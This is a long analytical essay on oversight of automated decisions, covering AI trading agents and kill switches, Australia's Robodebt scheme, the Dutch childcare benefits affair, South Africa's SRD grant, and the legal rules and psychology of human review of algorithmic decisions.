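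At a conference in Portugal on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers (2026) notes that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, Governor Andrew Bailey called for a kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

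Breeden is concerned that trading agents may respond alike to the same event. Johnson and colleagues' model predicts large swings when many traders share a few strategies, which is one reason such similarity would be dangerous. The market could crash even if every agent were working as its owner intended. Regulators therefore need to know whether anyone can observe and contain what the agents do together. The Bank is studying this in Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

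Most of this is preparation for something that has not yet happened. Regulators, who wrote their 2010 rules after the crash, now have a chance to write rules beforehand. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from an October survey of financial firms. Of the firms that answered the full survey, about 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so it is weak evidence about trading in particular.

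A kill switch is harder to design than a trading halt. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members of the consortium, which advises the Bank, feared that switching off an AI system could also block payments across the financial system. An investor can usually wait five minutes to sell a share. But suppose an agent manages a bank's cash as well as its trades, and the bank owes a second bank £50 million at noon. If a kill switch stops the agent at 11:59, the second bank may be unable to pay a third. The 2010 crisis in individual shares is a precedent, because it was partly caused by many firms stopping their programs at the same time.

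Members also doubted whether anyone could operate such a switch in time if agents shorten the interval between a decision and its effects. An automatic switch would be faster, but somebody has to define what triggers it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June distinguish trouble that spreads within minutes of an outage from errors that build up slowly across many firms. The slow errors may be visible only when somebody compares firms. If every bank's agent slightly underestimates the same risk, prices may stay stable for months without tripping a circuit breaker. An audit across firms would have a better chance of finding the error. Where human review is impractical, members suggested war games that test how systems react to unexpected data.

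### Who set the rules

In these markets, people still control the rules but no longer control individual trades. They review particular trades only afterward, for instance when exchanges cancel them. This has worked fairly well, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. Prices give a continuous public measure of trouble, exchanges can stop trading at a single point, and a short wait does most investors little harm. Even so, regulators learned how their halts interacted only from the failure of 2015.

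The rules were also discussed in public. A Senate subcommittee examined the crash within weeks (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). An advisory committee to the SEC and the CFTC published recommendations in February 2011, and the CFTC posted the public's comments on them. The exchanges themselves then wrote the first draft of the plan for price bands, people with no stake in an exchange could comment, and the SEC approved the plan. This arrangement is close to Teubner's reflexive law.

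Participation in the Bank of England's consortium is narrower. Of the 22 members listed in the February minutes, nine came from banks and building societies, and eight from other companies or a trade association, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Mastercard. Three were academics and two were independent. None represented a consumer group or a trade union. The consortium's views are not Bank policy. The public can read a summary of what members said that does not identify the speakers.

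Much of the detail probably belongs with specialists, since the subject is technical and savers and banks both want to avoid a crash. But some of the choices divide losses between people, as the 60% threshold did in 2010. A kill switch that leaves payments running would protect people waiting for their wages, but a faulty agent could go on moving deposits. A switch that stops everything would contain the agent but might leave the wages unpaid. Wage earners and depositors don't need to understand an order book to have a view on that choice, and the Bank could ask them before it builds the switch.

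## 2002 to 2026: automated welfare decisions and the checks that missed their errors

When a welfare agency's software goes wrong, somebody, usually a claimant, has to notice the error in a letter or a missing payment and then persuade the agency to change the program, because the agency has no market price that would drop. This took years in Australia and the Netherlands, and in South Africa the dispute is still before the courts, even though the rules at fault were simple enough for everyone involved to understand.

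### From the counter to the design office

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers were changing large public agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official who deals with a claimant has considerable discretion, such as whether to accept an excuse for a late form. Some agencies had become what they called system-level bureaucracies, where these officials had vanished and system analysts and software designers were the key people. They thought computers had almost perfected the application of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would get a fair hearing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe the older principle as "unit production", in which a person judges each case.

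This shift changes what an appeal can achieve. Suppose an official wrongly counts a student's scholarship as wages. If the student wins on appeal, the official will probably treat the next student correctly. If the mistake is in a program, an appeal body can cancel the student's debt without changing the program, which could repeat the mistake that night. The designer who could fix the program takes no part in the appeal and may never hear about it.

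Automation can make it harder to assign blame. The official can blame the computer, the designer can blame the managers who approved the design, and the minister can blame officials who mentioned no problem. But a single rule leaves better records than thousands of separate judgements, so investigators can find out later who knew about it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows both effects.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

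Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department worked from the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

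1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Ask the person to explain any shortfall.
5. Demand repayment if the person cannot.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and lives on benefit until the end of June. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The program spreads her wages over the whole tax year:

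A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have received A$450 too much each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The department also charged a 10% recovery fee, so it would demand A$6,435 from her even though she owed nothing.

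Averaging also understates her wages for July to December, but she received no benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel out. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on the scheme, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that compliance officers had previously examined the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and often asked employers for information. Under Robodebt they stopped doing so, and recipients had to disprove the department's figure. Some needed pay records from as far back as 2010. Failing to respond counted against recipients, and in a 2015 trial with 2,600 people, about 60% did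 not respond.

### The lawyers' warnings

The department had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the later royal commission, its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some differences may have been small, but an auditor who checked a single file at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding one.

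A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for the legislation. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", and its officials repeated the objection in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a version that contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". The minister, Scott Morrison, had signed an earlier brief saying that the plan needed new legislation. The royal commission found that he should have asked why the later version said it did not.

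The lawyers knew what the department was planning and judged it correctly, but they could not stop it because their advice went to officials who were under pressure to find savings and could ignore it. In August 2018 Social Services received draft advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, and paid for it, but nobody had it finalised or told the minister about it.

Front-line staff also noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisor in early 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017. McCarthy had relied on conversations like these when he objected to Habermas's picture of offices as systems without norms, but Taylor's superiors did not act on what she told them.

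### The tribunal's 431 decisions

Anyone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member reviewed the decision. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and that the method was therefore unlawful. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou reports that the department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and later concluded that it had no grounds for appeal.

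Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, so the department lost on this point roughly four times out of five. The department defended itself by saying that members disagreed, but according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law.

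Each ruling helped the person who had appealed but left the program unchanged. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. The department did not tell the tribunal about earlier rulings when new cases came up, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. It also never appealed. An appeal would have taken the question to a second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney told the commission the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake.

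Accepting defeat without appealing cost the department little. The average debt was about A$4,300, so 431 defeats of that size would have cost it about A$1.9 million, or 0.1% of the debts it had raised. An appeal would have put all the debts at risk. The phone operator in the earlier example made the same kind of calculation when it compared a fine with the cost of obeying the law.

The number of tribunal decisions is a poor excuse for missing Carney's ruling. The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read it, and told the commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. She had sent the department's chief lawyer summaries of the Robodebt cases in April 2017.

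A right to human review would have added little, because the tribunal's members were already reviewing the decisions. The 545 decisions amounted to roughly one for every 730 people with a debt. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appellants are not a random sample, but so many rulings on the same point should have prompted a wider inquiry. Nobody outside the department had a duty to add them up. Kyrou thinks the Administrative Review Council, which monitored administrative law, would probably have called publicly for an end to the scheme. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also launched Robodebt.

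### The ombudsman, parliament and the press

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017 and relied on the two departments to supply their legal advice. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January but did not mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained a new opinion from one of its authors, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The royal commission found that she had written it under pressure. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of the scheme, officials first held back the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed its plan.

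The Ombudsman sent out his draft report on 10 March, two days after Carney's unpublished ruling. The final report in April relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report in their defence. In 2019 a later Ombudsman planned to discuss the legal problem in a follow-up report, but dropped that section after the head of Human Services objected.

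Parliament had little control over the scheme because cabinet had approved it without new legislation. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme until it had fixed the unfairness, but could not compel anyone to act. Parliament had made the scheme harsher in 2016 by removing a six-year limit on the recovery of welfare debts.

Press criticism, which grew from December 2016, led the department to rename the scheme, suspend averaging for some reviews until August 2017 and require a manual step before staff used an average to calculate a debt, but the department did not give up averaging. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, wanted partly to improve the system and partly to save face. It also found that he had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

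Much of the public argument concerned a misleading number. The department said that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But the 80% included every debt the process produced, whether or not the person owed it. The woman in the example would have been counted in it if she could not find her payslips, even though her debt was false.

### The court and the aftermath

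On 4 February 2019 a welfare recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it five days later and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. On 27 March government lawyers advised that she had a good chance of winning. The department then took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, while a second recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a case.

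On 24 September, the Solicitor-General gave an opinion confirming that the method was unlawful. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. On 27 November, the court declared Amato's debt unlawful with the government's consent. This was more than four years after the scheme began and two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

A court judgment would have been public, and the department could not have limited its effect to one case. The prospect of such a judgment achieved what 431 questions from the tribunal had not. But it depended on recipients being willing to sue and to continue after the department made concessions on their own debts.

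In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the department had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

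Assigning blame took until March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that a public body audit automated decision-making. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. It also replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The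 president can also refer a case to a senior panel, whose guidance other members must consider in similar cases.

Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have exposed Robodebt in 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by settling the case. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, tests the reforms by imagining another flawed automated scheme. One of his first questions is how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem.

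### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the Council of State, the highest court for disputes over childcare benefits, supported a harmful reading of the law. The tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Officials read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her share might have to repay all €10,000.

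The Council of State upheld this "all or nothing" reading for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the administration could set a proportionate amount. It later acknowledged that it had upheld the strict reading for too long.

A risk model selected parents' applications for closer checks, partly by whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But officials examined the selected files themselves, and the all-or-nothing rule was their own reading of the law, which judges had approved.

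The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but this had little immediate effect. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts for an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. By then the administration had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents.

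Australian tribunal members mostly recognised the fault but could not change the rule. The Dutch Council of State had the power to change the Dutch rule but for years saw no fault in it. Giving a review body power over every similar case therefore means that its mistakes also affect all of those cases.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults under 60 who have an income of no more than R624 a month. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. Software checks their details against government databases and looks for deposits in their bank accounts.

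Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. If a cousin sends an applicant R700 to buy medicine for their grandmother, the applicant appears to be over the income limit.

The applicant could not explain this on appeal because the regulations did not allow new evidence. An appeal without new evidence mostly repeats the first decision. The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the procedure was too narrow, according to the ruling in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

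Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new regulations took effect. The regulations also lowered the income limit, so these figures do not show how much of the fall the software or the online form caused. A later settlement raised the limit again.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Twala ruled in their favour. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed.

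At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Checking 15 million people every month would take about 15,000 reviewers if each checked 50 files a day, but the order does not require this. The campaigners' lawyer pointed out that it lets new applicants who cannot apply online apply in person, while the online system continues for everyone else.

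Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The Department of Social Development has drafted a permanent system of income support, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment. The delay in reviewing the present rules is therefore also delaying public consultation on their replacement.

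The campaigners accuse the government of deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending low, allAfrica reports. The Treasury replies that the checks prevent fraud and that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The budget does give the government a reason to tolerate errors. The government estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, but the 2024/25 budget was R33.6 billion, enough for about 8 million people.

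Each wrongful refusal saves the government R4,440 a year. The campaigners' lawyer argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly. Ministers would have to defend that choice in public, whereas an out-of-date database can reduce the number of recipients without any debate.

### Automation, politics and closure

People and their political aims could explain all of these failures. The evidence for this is strong in Australia, where officials looking for savings concealed legal advice from cabinet and the Ombudsman. The department also began large-scale averaging manually in July 2015, a year before the online system started. Carney said he had seen from the budget papers that the legal foundation was missing.

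None of the three systems needed advanced AI. Robodebt relied on dividing by 26, the South African check compares deposits with a limit, and even the Dutch risk model only selected files for officials to examine. An honest department could have abandoned Robodebt in 2014.

Automation helps explain the scale of the harm. When compliance officers investigated by hand, they had time for only some of the files. A program that could send letters cheaply removed that limit, but it also eliminated the conversation in which an officer might have discovered the mistake. It saved less work than the government had hoped, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

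Luhmann's idea of closed subsystems is a less convincing explanation. The official who advised against an appeal understood well what a public ruling would do, and those who misled the Ombudsman knew why the 2014 advice mattered. A systems theorist could still say that the department treated legal defeats as losses to absorb. That describes its conduct well but does not show that it had no alternative.

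Robodebt partly supports Habermas. The November 2019 correction followed complaints from people with debts, was based on the reason Carney had given, and covered people who had never complained, but it came far too late to prevent most of the harm.

A statute could require an agency to suspend an automated method once a tribunal had rejected it in, say, 20 cases, until a court decided whether it was lawful. Settled cases would have to count too, or the agency could avoid the limit by giving in to each person who appealed. Robodebt would probably have reached that limit years before it ended. An automatic suspension would have done little in the Netherlands, where the Council of State agreed with the officials, or in South Africa, where appellants could not submit the evidence that would have shown the error. In those countries, somebody outside the agency would have had to take a random sample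 of refusals and repayment demands, ask the people affected what had happened, and have the power to challenge the rule itself.

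## 2016 to 2026: the legal duty to keep a human reviewer

Lawmakers have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them or to review them on request. The EU adopted the best-known of these rules, Article 22 of the GDPR, in 2016, and the UK and California have since passed their own. Human review did not stop Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though tribunal members rejected its method hundreds of times. So it matters when these rules apply and what they require the reviewer to do.

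### When each rule applies

| Rule | Trigger | Requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | No such decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents; safeguards such as human review if one of these applies | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision based solely on automated processing of personal data | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |
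| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system that the Act classes as high-risk | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies solely or primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone | No sole reliance; a person must corroborate the output if reliance is primary | 1 July 2027 |

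The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The fine came more than three and a half years after that period ended, and Uber is appealing.

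The case was relatively simple because, in the authority's view, no person had properly reviewed the deactivations. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, explains why the word "solely" in Article 22 makes other cases harder. If software ranks university applicants and an employee makes the final choice, the article may not apply, even if the employee always follows the ranking. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2017 by saying that human oversight must be more than a token gesture.

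The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant could have had no recourse against either firm, because the bureau would have made no decision and the bank could have pointed to an employee who took part in its own. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

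Under the judgment, how often people depart from a score matters legally. A bank that turns away 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score, whereas one that lends to 40 of every 100 probably does not. The court set no threshold between the two.

Article 14 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty because it applies to high-risk systems however much people take part in the decision. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and interrupt the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Laux objected that the draft Act gave little guidance on what makes oversight effective.

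Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July the EU postponed it from August 2026, when it was due to apply to most high-risk systems, and the law firm VdA gives December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also weakens a general duty on firms that supply or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

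California's law covers software that an employer relies on "primarily" as well as "solely". SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) argues that this may change little at work, because the person who corroborates a dismissal may be checking the software's conclusion against its own numbers. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process.

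### The gap in the UK safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 22C and relaxed the general ban the UK had inherited from the EU. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine if they provide the safeguards, but stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated" people's protections.

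The safeguards cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose two councils use the same program to assess applications for disabled parking permits. In the first, the program refuses an applicant automatically, and she gains the four rights in Article 22C. In the second, an official reads the program's recommendation, looks through the file and agrees to refuse the applicant. If his involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant has none of those rights, even if the program decided the outcome in practice. She can still ask for her data and use any ordinary appeal. But because the second council has fewer safeguards to provide, other councils have a reason to add an official to the process and overstate his role.

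Home Office officials still decide asylum claims, but they use one software tool to summarise interviews with asylum seekers and another to search country information. In a 2025 evaluation, the Home Office found that the summary tool saved 23 minutes a case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Officials who rely on the summary may miss these errors, but reading the whole transcript to catch them uses up most of the time saved.

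Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes, according to Doughty Street Chambers, that there is a significant risk that using these tools is unlawful. One concern in the opinion is that asylum seekers do not know that officials are using AI in their cases.

### Huq's argument from the duty to inquire

English law already limits how casually an official may rely on information. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an old case about schools could fill the gap that Article 22C leaves.

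In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools. This left it little time to select pupils for them, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan, but he lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew of the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

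Huq applies the duty to software. An official who decides with the help of AI remains legally responsible. If he relies heavily on a recommendation, knowing whether the system works may be central to deciding rationally. He, or the authority he works for, must therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily he relies on the system.

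For the parking permits, the second council might have to find out whether anyone had tested the program on people whose condition lets them walk on some days but not others. One good test would serve every later application, which makes this more practical than asking each official to work out the program's weaknesses from a single file.

The duty is weaker than it sounds, because the authority chooses what to investigate. Huq explains that a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A court will not intervene merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer, questions whether this standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, since what counts as enough information depends on the decision. Immigration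 law offers some support for this view. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) reports a recent case suggesting that the home secretary sometimes has a heavier duty of inquiry before detaining people than lawyers had thought.

Even if the courts agreed with Huq, the duty would bind only public authorities, so it would not help someone a bank turns down. Applicants would also have to go to court to enforce it, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know AI was involved.

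### What reviewers do with a recommendation

All these rules assume that a person can recognise a bad recommendation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that overseeing an automated system can be impossible for a person. Ben Green drew on her work in a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Crick (2026) recounts in *Human rights in the loop* that Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they often expect people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Such policies may then make matters worse by falsely reassuring people about a flawed system. Laux cites research in which people trusted an AI system more at first if they were told a human was in the loop.

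*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how large the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

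Training does not seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with errors planted by the researchers in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice, but it shows that trained doctors failed to correct many of the planted errors.

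Benefit officials may behave differently from doctors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Each participant received a prediction attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. The researchers found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a machine or a person. The civil servants did not do this, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits affair had made them more alert to discrimination.

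People can also trust software too little. Laux describes experiments in which people preferred human forecasts even after seeing an algorithm do better. In other experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm, but this effect faded among people with expertise. Nobody can therefore predict from general research how a particular office will use a particular program, so Green's demand that agencies test their own reviewers seems right.

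Records from working systems suggest that overrides can be very rare. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish labour offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the clerks agreed with the program or lacked the time or confidence to disagree.

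### Five seconds a file

The agency in the earlier example decides 100,000 claims a day and has twenty reviewers, each of whom can properly review 50 files. If a reviewer works for seven hours, or 420 minutes, a proper review takes 8.4 minutes. Suppose a new law requires a person to approve every decision and the agency hires nobody. Each reviewer now has 5,000 files a day:

420 minutes ÷ 5,000 files ≈ 5 seconds a file

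The agency could instead let the program approve claims and send only refusals to a person. If the program refuses a tenth of claims, each reviewer has 500 files and about 50 seconds per file. Reviewing all 10,000 refusals properly would take 200 people.

One can also estimate how often real reviewers would disagree with the program. Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers recognise, and f the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake. Then

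override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, and reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 1% of the correct ones. They would override 4.95% of refusals (4% correctly and 0.95% mistakenly), or 495 a day. If reviewers log only 50 overrides a day, they are catching at most 50 of the 500 errors. Similarly, if the Polish program was wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes.

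A low override rate is harmless if the program is almost always right, and a high rate is little evidence that reviewers are catching its errors. A reviewer who overturned every twentieth refusal without reading it would produce the expected override rate of 5%, but would catch only 25 of the 500 errors and reverse 475 correct decisions. The agency would learn more by having other reviewers decide a random sample of files without seeing the program's answer. It could also plant files with known errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 100, they recognise roughly 12% of such errors, whatever their overall override rate.

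Time for review costs less than these figures might suggest. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, the UK's benefits department handled the claims of about 24 million people in a year. One 8.4-minute review for each of them would take 3.36 million hours, or about 2,100 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. Many claimants receive several decisions a year, so reviewing every decision would take more staff. But a government that thinks review worthwhile could pay for much of it, so requiring a reviewer's signature without paying for the time to review is a choice.

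### Designing for overseers who fail

Laux accepts much of Green's criticism but wants to plan for reviewers' failures. Democracies do not assume that officials are honest and able, so they hold elections, divide powers and allow lawsuits. Laux argues that such arrangements make trust reasonable because they build in distrust, and derives six principles for overseeing AI from them. Applied to the benefits agency, they might work as follows:

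- Justification: the agency shows, preferably with tests, that its reviewers catch errors.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so they have less reason to please the agency in the hope of another contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide difficult cases together.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has all the power, and another with similar technical skill can check it.
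- Justiciability and accountability: claimants can appeal or sue if the review itself was careless.
- Transparency: the agency publishes how review works, how well reviewers perform and whether they use AI themselves.

The principles can conflict. Rotation may remove auditors just as they come to understand a system. Collective decisions also take more time, and their benefit depends on people judging separately. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of recognising an error and judge independently, a majority will recognise it

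0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. This triples the cost of review, and if all three have read the same misleading recommendation, they may make the same mistake. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux points out that a group of two is almost always too small to gain from pooling judgements, so a third would be needed.

Laux's proposal still needs trials and some agreement on what a good result is, which is easier to reach for preventing injuries than for fairness. The rest of the proposal could fail if an agency satisfied the principle of justification with a test that measured the wrong thing.

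In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what makes human review "meaningful". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes its report as finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

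Reviewing a file in five seconds would fail both conditions. Even 8.4 minutes might fail the committee's condition, because a reviewer who reads the program's recommendation first has already taken it into account. To avoid this, an agency could show the recommendation only after the reviewer has written down a provisional answer. This would save no time on those files, so the agency might do it for a random tenth of files and compare the results with the rest.

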